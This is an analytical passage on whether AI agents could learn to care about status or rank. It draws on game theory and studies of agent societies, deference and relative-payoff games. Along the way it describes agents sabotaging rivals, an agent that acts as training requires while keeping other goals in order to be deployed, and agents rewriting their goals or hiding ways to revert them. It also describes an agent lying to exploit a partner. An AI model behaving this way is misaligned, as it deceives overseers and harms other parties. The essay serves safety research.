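The strongest evidence against Bostrom's second doubt suggests that status symbols can spread even when they prove nothing. It comes from *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. The study simulated a society of 50 agents that all ran on the language model Gemma-3-27B. Each agent played a Los Angeles resident with an invented life story. Some had around $500, and others had more than $100,000.

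The simulation lasted five days, and each day the agents traded food, gadgets, clothes and accessories over five rounds. In the social version, each agent also went on a first date with a different partner after each day's trading. It learned one thing its partner was wearing, such as a Rolex watch, and the two talked for 80 turns. In the non-social version, the agents only traded. Cross and colleagues ran each version ten times and measured how much of the agents' buying and bidding went to expensive status goods.

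| Version | Share of purchases | Share of bids |
|---|---|---|
| Real brands, no dates | 21% | 12% |
| Real brands, with dates | 35% | 31% |
| Invented brands, no dates | 18% | 19% |
| Invented brands, with dates | 29% | 33% |
| Real brands, with dates and fixed prices | 48% | 45% |

The invented brands were a test of whether the model was merely repeating what it had read about Chanel and Rolex. The effect was about as large without the famous names, but the invented goods had similar prices and advertising text, so the agents could still recognise them as luxuries.

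Cross and colleagues held prices at their starting levels to test whether the agents wanted the goods because they were getting more expensive. Demand went up when prices couldn't rise, though agents could also afford more of the goods then. The paper concludes that social exposure drives demand, not cost. That conclusion is too strong, because a luxury handbag still cost far more than a cheap one. The test shows that demand didn't depend on rising prices, but not that agents would still have wanted the goods if they had been cheap.

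Another experiment was a better test of a free symbol. Agents chose the colour of their social media banner, and no colour cost more or was more useful than another. After dates, the Los Angeles agents chose green more often and violet less often. A second group, playing people from Kerala in India, chose green more than 70% of the time even without dates, and more often with them. This shows that a free convention can spread. It is less clear that the convention was about status, since using the same colour as everyone else shows that you belong but doesn't put you above anyone.

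All these agents were also playing human characters. Before acting, each had to consider what a person like its character would do, and people try to impress each other on first dates. The results may reflect only the model's ability to predict human behavior, and they don't show that an AI agent running a laboratory would want a handbag or an equivalent status symbol.

Cross and colleagues think their agents bought what they had seen others wear and heard others praise. Such copying still matters, because it doesn't require a hidden quality that the agent wants to prove. An agent that copies its peers would therefore have no reason to stop if an auditor certified everybody's wealth.

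Agents that never imitate anyone could also uphold an arbitrary ranking. Postlewaite describes a version of the marriage model in which men start with ranks unrelated to wealth, and sons inherit them. By custom, the wealthiest women marry the highest-ranked men. If a woman breaks the custom by choosing a richer man of lower rank, her son gets the lowest rank and marries badly. In some economies this is enough to make everyone follow the custom, even though nobody values rank and nobody is hiding anything. The same could happen among the laboratories if each one refused to work with any agent that had worked with an outcast.

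### What full verification would leave

If agents could one day inspect one another's abilities, values and intentions perfectly and without effort, rank would no longer be useful as evidence. A lender that could see whether a borrower would repay wouldn't need to check its rank, so high rank would no longer help an agent get credit. Agents also couldn't bluff. The stronger agent would still get its way in many disputes, so agents would have a reason to become stronger, but not to look stronger. A reputation for never backing down, which can serve as a commitment, would matter less if agents could prove their commitments directly. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might do this by scanning one another and controlling their own motivation.

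Agents would still compete for partners even if they could inspect each other perfectly. Nothing is hidden in the original marriage model, and people still save too much because the richest person wins the richest partner. Suppose two equally able laboratories want the same partner, the better one will win it, and winning is worth 6 units. Each can improve by buying computing power. Perfect inspection would reveal even the smallest lead, so each would have a reason to spend slightly more than the other, as long as it spent less than 6. With verification, the laboratories would compete to be the best rather than to look the best, which might produce better research but could use just as much of the town's electricity.

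Attention would work similarly. If agents could inspect proposals without effort, they could recognize a good one even from an unknown agent. But each agent would still have time to carry out only a few proposals, and would choose the best ones.

Agents could escape these contests in other ways. If the sought-after partner sold its time to the highest bidder, rank would matter less. The two laboratories could also agree not to buy extra power, and perfect inspection would let each check that the other meant to keep its word. An arbitrary ranking would be harder to end by agreement. Even if every agent could see that it meant nothing, those at the top would lose by giving it up and would want something in return.

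## Could training or bargaining produce agents that care about relative standing?

Agents might also come to want rank for its own sake. Macé and colleagues don't trace how an AI system could acquire such a wish, but they do describe four routes to spite:

1. Others may give way to an agent that they believe would welcome a fight, so spite can win it better terms.
2. Training may reward an agent for beating its rivals, and harming them is one way to do that.
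3. An agent may copy people, who are sometimes spiteful.
4. An agent may learn a useful habit, such as punishing cheats, and carry it too far.

All four routes could also produce a concern for status, but some are more likely to than others. Training by comparison favours a wish to be ahead even more directly than it favours spite, and human writing contains much more striving for status than pure malice. The bargaining route is weaker for status than for spite, because an agent that only wants to stay ahead is a less frightening opponent than one that enjoys harming others.

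### When harming a rival pays

Suppose a developer runs n agents and keeps those that score above the average of their rivals. One agent can lower a rival's score by h, at a cost of c to its own. The average of its n − 1 rivals then falls by h/(n − 1), so the agent's lead over that average changes by

h/(n − 1) − c

and the sabotage pays if this is above zero. The table shows the result for c = 1 and h = 4.

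| Number of agents (n) | Fall in rivals' average | Change in the agent's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | +3 |
| 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 4 | 1.33 | +0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

With five agents, as in the laboratory example, this sabotage only breaks even, and with more than five it results in a net loss. But suppose an agent can jam a network that all its rivals use, so that each of them loses h. Their average then falls by h, so the agent benefits whenever h is greater than c, regardless of the number of agents. A large population therefore removes much of the reason to attack a single rival, but not to attack something that all the rivals depend on.

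The sabotage no longer benefits any agent if they all do it. If four agents each sabotage a different rival, each loses 1 unit by sabotaging and 4 by being sabotaged, so all four are 5 units worse off and their ranking is unchanged.

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone follows it, a lone deviant can't do better than the rest. The standard theory assumes an infinite population, in which hurting one opponent has no effect on the average payoff. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) showed that in a finite population, a player following a stable strategy acts to raise its own payoff and to lower its competitors' payoffs. This effect is stronger in smaller populations.

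*Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) explains that, with only two players, a strategy is stable in Schaffer's sense if it never earns less than whatever plays against it. Selection then depends only on the difference between the two payoffs, as if the rank weight β were infinite. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model by Morgan and Steiglitz that also covers finite values of β. Players in this model maximise x − dy, where x is their own payoff, y is their opponent's, and d is a "degree of spite" from 0 to 1. A rank weight of β gives the same choices as d = β/(1 + β), so β = 1 corresponds to d = 0.5. Spite can evolve in this model because selection depends on how each player did in its own encounters, not on how its strategy did across the whole population.

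Selection of this kind can also make agents turn down good deals. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) applied Schaffer's idea to small groups, such as neighbouring countries, and found that the players chose violent conflict over a peaceful division more often than ordinary self-interest would predict. Suppose one agent can have 40 units and its rival 60, or they can fight and end up with 30 each. An agent that wants as much as possible accepts the 40, but one that maximises its lead fights, because it would rather be level than 20 behind.

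An agent also gains less from harming rivals when it can affect only some of those it is compared with. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, separates the players in an agent's own game from those who only watch and compare results. Suppose there are 25 agents in five equal regions, and each can affect only the other four in its own region. If an agent gives up c to reduce the payoff of each of those four by h, the average payoff of its 24 rivals falls by h/6, so the agent gains on that average only if h is more than six times c. With a thousand agents and still only four in reach, h would have to be more than about 250 times c. Oesterheld's split tournament weakens the incentive to sabotage for the same reason.

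Outsiders can gain from this kind of spite. In Ireland's model of competing firms, a firm hurts its rivals by producing more, which lowers the price. Suppose there are five firms in a market where a 1% price rise cuts demand by 1%. Their profit margin is 20% of the price if they compare themselves with a large population of firms, of which they are a tiny part, but zero if they compare themselves only with each other, so their customers pay less. The town in the laboratory example would also gain if the agents competed by selling cheaper medicines, but not if they competed by buying up electricity.

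### Is current training a contest?

Developers compare models constantly, but most of the comparisons offer no way to hurt a rival. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text and has no rivals at all. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets an "advantage" of

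A = (r − μ)/σ

where r is the attempt's score, μ is the average score of the group and σ is its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the right ones.

This closely resembles keeping the agents that beat the average, except that the attempts run separately, so none can lower another's score. In the derivation's terms, h is zero, and an attempt can beat the average only by being right.

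Some methods for training models on human preferences are explicitly contests. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) describes a line of research that treats the problem as a two-player zero-sum game between policies (a policy is a model's way of choosing its output). Each policy does better when people prefer its answers to the other's. It can achieve this only by producing better or more appealing answers, because it can't make the other policy's answers worse.

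Beliaev (2026), in *Agon*, went further and trained two models to outdo each other at mathematics. One model drafts a solution, and the other reads a summary of it, without the final answer, before solving the problem itself. The second model gets 2 points for a correct answer and a third point if the first model was wrong. The two swap roles at every step. With a small base model, the pair solved 61% of a set of hard problems. Pairs trained without the extra point solved 46%, and a model trained alone that then refined its own first attempt solved 35%.

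Beliaev also tried a reward that included the model's score minus its rival's. The result was 49%, which is within the noise of 46%, even though this reward sounds more competitive than the extra point. The rival's draft is finished before the second model starts, so the second model can't change the rival's score, and subtracting that score teaches it nothing new on average.

The extra point clearly helped, but Beliaev acknowledges that it may not have worked by making the models competitive. It increases the reward for correct answers when the model is given a bad draft, so it may simply have put more weight on hard cases. The drafting model also had no incentive to mislead its partner, because its reward did not depend on the partner's result. If developers rewarded it for the other model's mistakes, it could learn to put plausible errors into its drafts.

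Developers also compare whole models when choosing which candidate to release, as do customers when choosing which one to use. A model tested alone can't harm its competitors, but an agent that works among other companies' agents might be able to. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have trained agents by treating other agents as a fixed part of the environment.

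Piche and colleagues trained language models by having them play games together. In one game, two players repeatedly split ten coins. In a typical round, each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and each player learns its own value by talking to its partner. If both demand all the coins, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If they always give the coins to the player who values them more, the average is 50. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agents to tell the truth about their values and then demand everything, so they averaged 27.5.

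These agents became greedy, but the result doesn't show that they cared about rank, because each was rewarded only for its own score. Greed can look like rivalry when there is something to divide. To tell them apart, one could let an agent give up one of its coins to destroy two of its rival's. A greedy agent would refuse unless it expected to benefit later.

### From winning to wanting to win

Even if developers trained agents in contests that rewarded sabotage, the agents might not end up wanting to win. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose three agents all sabotage their rivals in training. One wants to be ahead. Another wants to do research and knows that the developer retires low scorers. A third has only learned to block rivals whenever a scoreboard is visible. They all get the same score, so training doesn't favour one goal over another.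 Once the contest ends, only the first still has a reason to care about its rank.

Macé and colleagues consider two accounts of how training might settle on one of these goals. On the first account, early training matters a lot because the agent picks up rough motives that help it score well, such as "harm others in these circumstances", and some of them later develop into a stable goal. Removing contests from early training would then help, but only if developers could predict which motives the agent would pick up and what they would become. On the second account, the order of training matters little, and the result depends on what the training rewards and which solutions a neural network finds most easily. Choosing a less competitive reward could still help, unless the network tended towards an unrelated goal and merely acted as the training required.

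That last possibility is the most serious objection to the selection route. An agent that understands its training might compete fiercely because it wants to be deployed, whatever its goal. Removing every contest would change how it behaved in training without changing what it wanted. Macé and colleagues say they aren't confident that anyone can reduce spite in misaligned AI systems. They still think it is worth trying, because some of the changes may require few resources, and because an agent will usually try to preserve its goals, so they may last longer than its other features.

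An agent may also learn to pursue relative standing only in some situations, as people seem to do. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) cites studies, with the caveat that they are not strong evidence, in which young children tended to maximise their own payoff even in games designed to reward beating the other player. Older children were better at telling which kind of game they were in. An agent that learned this distinction would compete in tournaments and cooperate elsewhere, but one trained almost entirely in tournaments could learn to compete everywhere.

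Human revenge probably evolved to deter attacks, but Macé and colleagues point to evidence that people take revenge even on partners they will never meet again, and often in ways that make little sense as deterrence. They add that training may fail to correct threats that always work. If the threatened punishment is so severe that no agent ever cheats, no agent suffers the harm of carrying it out, so training never discourages excessive punishment. Similarly, an agent disposed to start a damaging dispute over every insult might do well in training if its rivals had learned never to insult it. The disputes would begin only when it met agents that hadn't learned this.

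### What agents could learn from people

Learning to imitate people may be more likely to make models care about status than to make them spiteful. Macé and colleagues note that few people want to harm everyone unconditionally, although the wish to punish wrongdoers is very common. Concern for reputation, credit and respect is also very common, and it appears in much of the writing that language models learn from. A model trained to predict what a negotiator or a scientist would do next has to predict how they would respond to being outranked.

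Negotiators also often assume that one side can gain only at the other's expense, even when a better deal for both is available. An agent trained on their transcripts could learn to bargain as if it cared about getting more than the other side. A system that tries to infer human preferences from behaviour could also confuse two motives, because a person who accepts large losses to protect their honour leaves the same kind of record as one who enjoys hurting others.

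Training on human writing more reliably gives an agent the ability to act like a status-seeker than the wish to be one, because a model that can write characters who crave status can also write characters who don't care about it. Further training then favours some of these characters over others. Even if it made agents modest towards users, it might leave rivalry between agents in place.

### Better terms for a touchy agent

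Selection and imitation happen to an agent during training. In bargaining, an agent could have its own reasons to start caring about rank.

Suppose two laboratory agents must divide 100 units of computing time, and both get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that cares only about its own share will accept a single unit if the alternative is nothing. With the formula U = x + β(x − y), an agent accepts a share s only if

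s ≥ 100β/(1 + 2β)

which is about 8 units at β = 0.1, 33 at β = 1 and 48 at β = 10. A rival that knows the agent's β must therefore offer it more. The agent that resents being behind gets more computing time than the one that doesn't mind, and it gets it without a fight.

However, a status-seeker's minimum never reaches 50, so two status-seekers can always agree. If the talks fail, the agents are level, so a wish to be ahead gives neither of them a reason to refuse an equal split. A spiteful agent that loses two units of utility for every unit its rival gets will refuse anything below 67, and two agents like that can never agree. The commitment route therefore gives more reason to expect a moderate concern for standing, or a strong dislike of being treated as an inferior, than a wish to dominate.

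The advantage also depends on the rival seeing what the agent cares about. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which selection doesn't favour such preferences if nobody can observe them. So better inspection would make a real dislike of being outranked more useful, because others could see that it was real, although inspection would also make display less useful.

Macé and colleagues also single out games like Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The more likely one driver is to keep going, the more the other gains by swerving, so an agent that visibly can't bear to swerve will often win.

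An agent that doesn't care about relative standing might change itself so that it does. Normally, an agent has a strong reason not to change its goals, because its future self would then stop pursuing the present ones. Bargaining can create an exception. Suppose an agent that cares only about research expects to get 1 unit of computing time as it is, and 34 if its rival can see that it hates to be outdone. Its present goal favors the change, because 34 units allow more research. Pretending wouldn't work if the rival could inspect the agent, since the rival would know that it would accept 1 unit. After the change, the agent would care about standing for its own sake, even though it adopted the preference only to do more research.

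There are several reasons to doubt that this would happen often:

- The agent would need the ability to rewrite its goals, and its developers might not allow it.
- The rival would have to believe that the change was permanent. An agent that can change its goals once can probably change them back, and it might have hidden a way to do so.
- A bond or an enforceable contract could make the same threat credible without changing what the agent wants.
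- Agents also choose their partners, and most would prefer a partner that wants its allies to do well. An agent that rewrote its goals to attract allies would lower its β, not raise it.

If both agents adopted β = 1, neither would have an advantage over the other. Each would refuse less than 33 units, so they would have to settle on a split that gave each between 33 and 67. But both would now care about rank in everything else they did, so each would turn down lopsided joint projects that it would once have accepted, and lose what it would have gained from them.

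### Competing on behalf of an owner

Agents may also compete for rank because their owners tell them to. An owner might want the leading laboratory for the prestige, or just think that first place is good for business. The agent could follow the instruction without caring about rank, and unlike a status-seeker, it would stop when the owner told it to. Until then, the town couldn't easily tell which kind of agent it was dealing with.

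An owner who cares only about profit can still gain from an agent that cares about rank. In a 1984 model by Vickers, which Ireland extends, owners hire managers who may care about size or market share as well as profit. If rivals expect a manager to produce a lot, they produce less themselves, so an aggressive manager can earn more profit than one who tries only to maximise it. But every owner has the same reason to hire an aggressive manager, so all the firms produce more than they would under profit-maximising managers, and their owners make less profit.

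Ireland finds that this outcome wouldn't last if firms copied whoever did best, because a firm with a still more aggressive manager could always do better than its neighbours. It could last if the firms in one market were a negligible part of all the firms being compared. An AI agent could fill the manager's role particularly well, since an owner could specify its goals in writing and might be able to show them to rivals. Owners would then be giving their agents a concern for relative standing that the owners themselves lack.

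If the owners do want rank for its own sake, no AI could satisfy them all. A single, very capable AI that served all five laboratory owners equally could build each of them a yacht, but it could rank only one of them above the other four. It might try to meet a need behind the wish for rank, such as security or respect. But some people want the rank itself, and an AI that changed their wish, or made them feel they were first when they weren't, would not be giving them what they wanted.

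This argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out a compromise. The owners presumably want many other things, and all five might prefer a rich world with a fair contest to a poor one without it. A shared AI could look for such a compromise, even if it couldn't grant every wish. Five separate AIs, each loyal to one owner, would have no duty to look for one. Making each agent obey its owner would not end the contest between the owners, and might give them much better ways to compete.

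### What developers could change

Macé and colleagues suggest several changes to training that would reduce the pressure towards spite, and most would also reduce the pressure to care about rank. The simplest is to select agents for absolute rather than relative performance. An agent would then gain nothing merely by lowering a rival's score. It could still harm the rival to get more for itself, as the greedy coin-splitters did. Developers would also lose whatever benefit competition brings. In Beliaev's experiment, the extra point brought a gain of 15 percentage points, though the developers might get the same gain by giving more weight to hard cases without mentioning a rival.

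Developers who want to keep some comparison between agents could add a minimum standard. Ireland gives an example in which a firm tries a new strategy and loses 1, while its direct rival loses 10 and two firms elsewhere gain 2 each. The new strategy beats the average of the other three firms, which is −2. But a firm that is making money has little reason to copy one that has gone bankrupt. Similarly, a developer could reject any agent whose own results were poor, even if it had made its rivals' results worse. This would rule out the most self-destructive sabotage, but not sabotage that left the agent's own results above the minimum.

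Another proposal is to replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and to remove games like Chicken. Macé and colleagues make an exception for safety methods that depend on a contest, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Developers would want evidence that the change didn't make their agents less capable.

Concern for status is harder to filter out of human examples than spite is. A developer could remove transcripts of cruel revenge without losing much. But concern for standing is mixed into ordinary life, including apologies, job references and scientific credit, and an assistant that had never seen it would understand people badly. Filtering the examples that show an agent how to behave would probably be more practical than filtering the much larger body of text from which it learns about the world. Even then, someone would have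 to decide which examples to remove. Macé and colleagues, who want agents to be able to punish cheats, say researchers still need good tests to tell justified punishment from spite.

The main worry about all these changes is that other agents would exploit an agent that no longer cared about outdoing them. A rival could offer it 1 unit out of 100 and expect it to accept. Macé and colleagues think this risk is fairly small, because other agents may not know how spiteful the agent is, or may have committed themselves to a strategy before finding out. They also point out that if the agent's goals are bad, its developers needn't mind others exploiting it.

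The coin-splitting experiment shows that the worry is reasonable. Piche and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the two players' combined score. These agents did almost perfectly with one another, averaging 49.9, but against greedy agents they got 17.5 while their opponents got 50.6. Another agent, trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to think only briefly, learned to exploit it. Rock-paper-scissors hands decided which player valued the coins more, and the agent sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock.

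Advantage Alignment did better. It rewards an agent for helping its partner when the agent has recently been doing well, and for hurting its partner when it has been doing badly. The resulting agents averaged 41.6 with one another and lost narrowly to greedy agents, 26.2 to 30.0. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to get as much as it could from one of the Advantage Alignment agents, the new agent learned to cooperate. An agent can therefore defend itself without always wanting to be ahead.

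But this defence relies on retaliation, and Macé and colleagues warn that training agents to punish could produce agents that want to punish for its own sake. The method is also unreliable so far. Two of the eight training runs ended with greedy agents, and when Piche and colleagues tried it on a different model, Olmo 3, without adjusting the settings, all three runs broke down.

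## Do today's AI agents act as if rank matters to them?

Studies of present AI agents report that hierarchies form among them, that they defer to partners with grander titles, and that they sometimes give something up to finish ahead of a rival. These findings are easy to confuse, but only the third is evidence that agents care about their position relative to others. A hierarchy can form among agents that don't care about it, and an agent that defers to a "senior expert" may be following instructions.

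### Pecking orders without ambition

Hierarchies can form by themselves even among simple agents that don't use language. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of agents on repeated games of Chicken. The software paired agents at random, and each agent saw only who its opponent was before choosing to keep going or swerve. All 300 runs ended in a dominance hierarchy, meaning that in each pair one agent kept going clearly more often than the other. Most groups developed a hierarchy of their own, and some hierarchies contained loops, in which A dominated B, B dominated C and C dominated A. When the researchers moved some trained agents into a group of untrained ones, the untrained agents learned the old hierarchy.

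The training rewarded each agent only for its own score, so nothing in it favoured a wish for rank, but the game produces hierarchies anyway. Suppose an agent scores 3 if it keeps going while its opponent swerves, and the opponent scores 1. If both swerve, each scores 2, and if they crash, each scores 0. An agent then does better to swerve against an opponent that always keeps going (1 instead of 0) and to keep going against one that always swerves (3 instead of 2). Once luck has made one agent slightly bolder than another, both do best by exaggerating the difference.

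Agents that cared strongly about relative standing would have played differently. Under the formula U = x + β(x − y), where β is the weight on relative standing, swerving against an agent that keeps going gives a utility of 1 − 2β and crashing gives 0, so any agent with β above 0.5 would rather crash. A stable hierarchy requires some agents to accept a low rank, so if anything, seeing one in this game suggests that β is low.

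Networks of language-model agents also become unequal. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let 100 agents answer questions, hold debates and choose how strongly to connect to one another. Types of agent that were already prominent attracted more connections, and weaker models sometimes ended up at the centre. However, the software also introduced agents to one another according to how prominent their type was, so part of the effect came from the set-up.

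*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) describes a similar process in teams of agents. Claims that the team took up early attracted more work, including more objections, and the agents that made those claims stayed central. An agent could join the elite because it happened to propose its idea first.

These hierarchies matter even if no agent wants them. In Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks, true evidence spread well when stronger models were at the centre, but when weaker models were there, the network amplified their made-up claims. A town that relied on such a network would have reason to care which models were at the centre, but it couldn't conclude that any of them had tried to get there.

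### Is Moltbook a status contest?

Moltbook, a Reddit-style website for AI agents that opened in January 2026, might seem the best place to look for agents competing for status. Agents post, comment and vote on each other's contributions. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the site also has a reputation score, called karma, and a leaderboard based on it.

Attention on Moltbook is extremely unequal. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) measured inequality over the first twelve days with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one account has everything. The coefficient was 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming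 interactions.

But these figures only measure where attention went. Early accounts collected more upvotes partly because they had more time to do so, and the median account was active for less than three minutes, too short to build much of a reputation. Price and colleagues explicitly avoid claims about what the accounts intended.

It isn't clear that karma measures respect. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) calls karma a robust indicator of trust because agents with more karma tended to have more followers. But the correlation was only 0.43, so differences in karma account for less than a fifth of the variation in follower numbers. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, and that votes were a poor indicator of quality.

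A better sign that agents want status would be if they changed their behaviour to win more votes. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they do. It measured the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted post. The average was about 60% among agents with the most karma and about 35% among agents in the middle of the karma ranking. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents respond strongly to social rewards.

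This measure needs a comparison with chance. Suppose votes have no effect, and an agent's best post is equally likely to be any of its posts. An agent with three posts will then make a third of them after its best one, on average, and an agent with a hundred will make almost half. Much of the fall from 60% to 35% could therefore come from low-karma agents having posted less. The 60% is still above what chance predicts, but posts "minting" a digital token could explain that. On 9 February alone, agents published 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's posts. An agent that had its best post in the first week and then started minting would look as if praise had made it post more.

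Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used a more careful test in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* They divided each agent's posts into batches and checked whether its next batch was more like its recent successful posts and less like its recent failures. Any shift toward the successes was no larger than the shift they measured after randomly shuffling the scores. This test examined what agents wrote, while Feng and colleagues measured how much they wrote, so both results could be right. But an agent trying to climb the rankings would presumably write more of the kind of post that had scored well.

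The same study found no lasting leaders, and the most influential agents changed from day to day. When the researchers published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts, only one post received recommendations of accounts or posts that existed, and those recommendations conflicted. The site has a leaderboard, but it hardly has a status ranking if its members can't name anyone they respect.

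These studies may also have measured human behaviour, since an account may chase karma because its owner wants it. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, classified accounts by the timing of their posts. Moltbook agents normally wake up on a regular schedule, so irregular posting suggests that a human is prompting them. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced, with the rest unclear. Security researchers had also found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents.

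Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million posts and interactions among 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, an older social network for language-model agents. They found that similar agents tended to connect and that agents influenced one another. Agents could do both without wanting rank, so the study doesn't settle the question either.

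### Giving way to a title

Barkett tested deference directly by adapting a 1972 experiment on people. Two models read the same film review, and each rated how positive it was on a scale from 0 to 1. They then learned each other's titles, saw both ratings and could revise their own. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating toward its partner's. The table shows how often this happened, with about 500 trials per row. In the mixed pairs, the first model is GPT-4.1-nano and the second is the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

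| Pair | Labels (first / second) | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Senior / junior | 24% | 59% |
| Identical | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| Mixed | Senior / junior | 37% | 78% |
| Mixed | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| Mixed | None | 76% | 75% |
| Mixed | Junior / senior | 77% | 74% |

The labels clearly affected pairs of identical models. In mixed pairs, they had an effect only when they matched the difference in ability, and then only by making the stronger model more stubborn. Giving the weaker model the senior title didn't put it in charge. Barkett concludes that real differences in capability override labels.

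The evidence for the second half of that conclusion, that capability took over, is weaker than it looks. When the labels were equal or absent, the stronger model deferred about as often as the weaker one. If the models were tracking ability, the weaker one should have deferred more. A simpler explanation may be that mixed pairs had more chances to defer, regardless of which model was stronger. A model can defer only when its rating differs from its partner's, and two different models probably disagree more often than two copies of the same model.

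The labels also worked more like orders than like social cues. In a pilot, Barkett described the senior partner's credentials, such as a PhD and years of experience, and found a gap of only 6 percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance. The 35-point gap appeared only after Barkett named a team leader in the prompt and specified whose judgment should carry more weight. Barkett makes the same point, and suggests that models learn to follow explicit authority because their training rewards following instructions.

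Also, GPT-4.1-nano is a small model from April 2025, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is even older. A stronger model might ignore a title when it is sure of its answer, or it might be better at noticing the subtle cues these models missed.

Barkett warns that status-seeking AI could deceive people or resist correction, but the experiment gave the models no chance to seek status. One could test whether the junior model wants to be senior by offering it a promotion if it gives up something else it is trying to get, such as a higher score on the task.

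### Paying for a lead

To test whether agents care about their position relative to others, researchers have to offer them a lead that requires giving something up. The simulated shoppers in Cross and colleagues' study paid for status goods, but they were playing human characters. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) tried to test this more directly in *neuralFOMO*, with eight language models playing as themselves.

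In each game, a model chose one of four options that gave points to itself and to a peer. It was then told whether it was ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and could change its choice. Finally, it was told what the peer had supposedly chosen and could change again. The four score messages and four peer choices made 16 versions of the game. With 56 pairings of models, there were 896 conversations for each of three payoff tables.

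The options below come from the most useful of the three tables. The last column shows which values of β would make each option the best, based on the formula for U.

| Option | Own points | Peer's points | Lead | Best if β is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | below 0.2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | +3 | 0.2 to 2 |
| C | 2 | −2 | +4 | 2 to 3 |
| D | −1 | −6 | +5 | above 3 |

An agent that moves from A to B loses 1 point but improves its lead by 5, which is worthwhile if β is above 1/5. Moving from B to C means losing 2 more points to improve the lead by only 1, so β must be above 2. Moving from C to D means losing another 3 points for the same improvement, so β must be above 3. An agent that chose B might therefore care only slightly about its lead, while one that chose D would have to care about it more than three times as much as about its own points.

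The models behaved quite differently. Llama 4 Maverick was the most competitive. It moved to options that heavily penalised the peer, even when that meant fewer points for itself, which in this table means C or D. If it was following the formula, its β was above 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B, which puts their β between 0.2 and 2. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash adjusted their choices to what the peer did. Grok 3 mini put its own points first.

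Some models also explained their choices by comparing their own results with a peer's. In one game, GPT-5-mini said it rejected A because the peer would gain more, "leaving me worse off comparatively". A model that considered only its own points would have had no reason to mention the peer's gain.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues' labels for these choices are less reliable. They call Mistral Small 3.2 consistently cooperative for choosing option B in another table, but they say Claude and DeepSeek, which made the same choice there, were maximising relative advantage behind an ethical justification. Option A would have given the model 5 points and the peer 7, while B gives them 4 and 2. Choosing B leaves the model 1 point worse off and the peer 5 points worse off, so it is hard to see how it is cooperative for any of these models.

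### The tables don't match their descriptions

According to the paper, the gap between the players is constant in one table, grows with the model's own points in another, and shrinks as those points rise in the third. The printed tables don't match this description. In all three, the model's own points fall from A to D, and its lead changes as follows.

| Paper's name for the table | A | B | C | D |
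|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gap | −2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Increasing gap | −2 | +3 | +4 | +5 |
| Decreasing gap | −4 | +3 | +3 | +1 |

In the "constant" table, the gap jumps by 4 points between A and B. In the "increasing" table, the lead grows as the model's own points fall, which makes this the table with a real trade-off. Ramamoorthy and colleagues say instead that earning more points also widens the lead there, so that both motives favour the same choice. The "decreasing" table is supposed to contain the trade-off, but B beats C and D for any β, since both give the model fewer points and neither gives it a bigger lead.

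The mistake seems to be in the descriptions, not in the printed numbers. In the "constant" table, the paper gives Claude and DeepSeek scores of 0.125, 1.0 and 0.4167, exactly what its formulas produce for option B as printed.

When a model moves from B to C in the "constant" table, it and its peer each lose 3 points, so its lead stays the same. A status-seeker would never do that, however high its β, but a spiteful agent might. The paper's main example of envy is Qwen 3 giving up 4 points by switching from A to C after an aggressive move by its peer. It could have had the same lead by switching to B and giving up only 1 point. So Qwen was either punishing its peer or miscalculating.

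Poor calculation may explain some of these choices. In one transcript, a DeepSeek model chose D and gave the mistaken explanation that scores of −3 for itself and −4 for the peer would leave the peer one point ahead.

One of the paper's three scores, "self-first", is also easy to misread. By its formula, the score is zero when a model takes the most points it can and rises as the model gives points up, but Ramamoorthy and colleagues treat a high value as self-interest. When they write that self-interest increased from one table to the next, the models were giving up more points.

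### Other reasons to choose a lead

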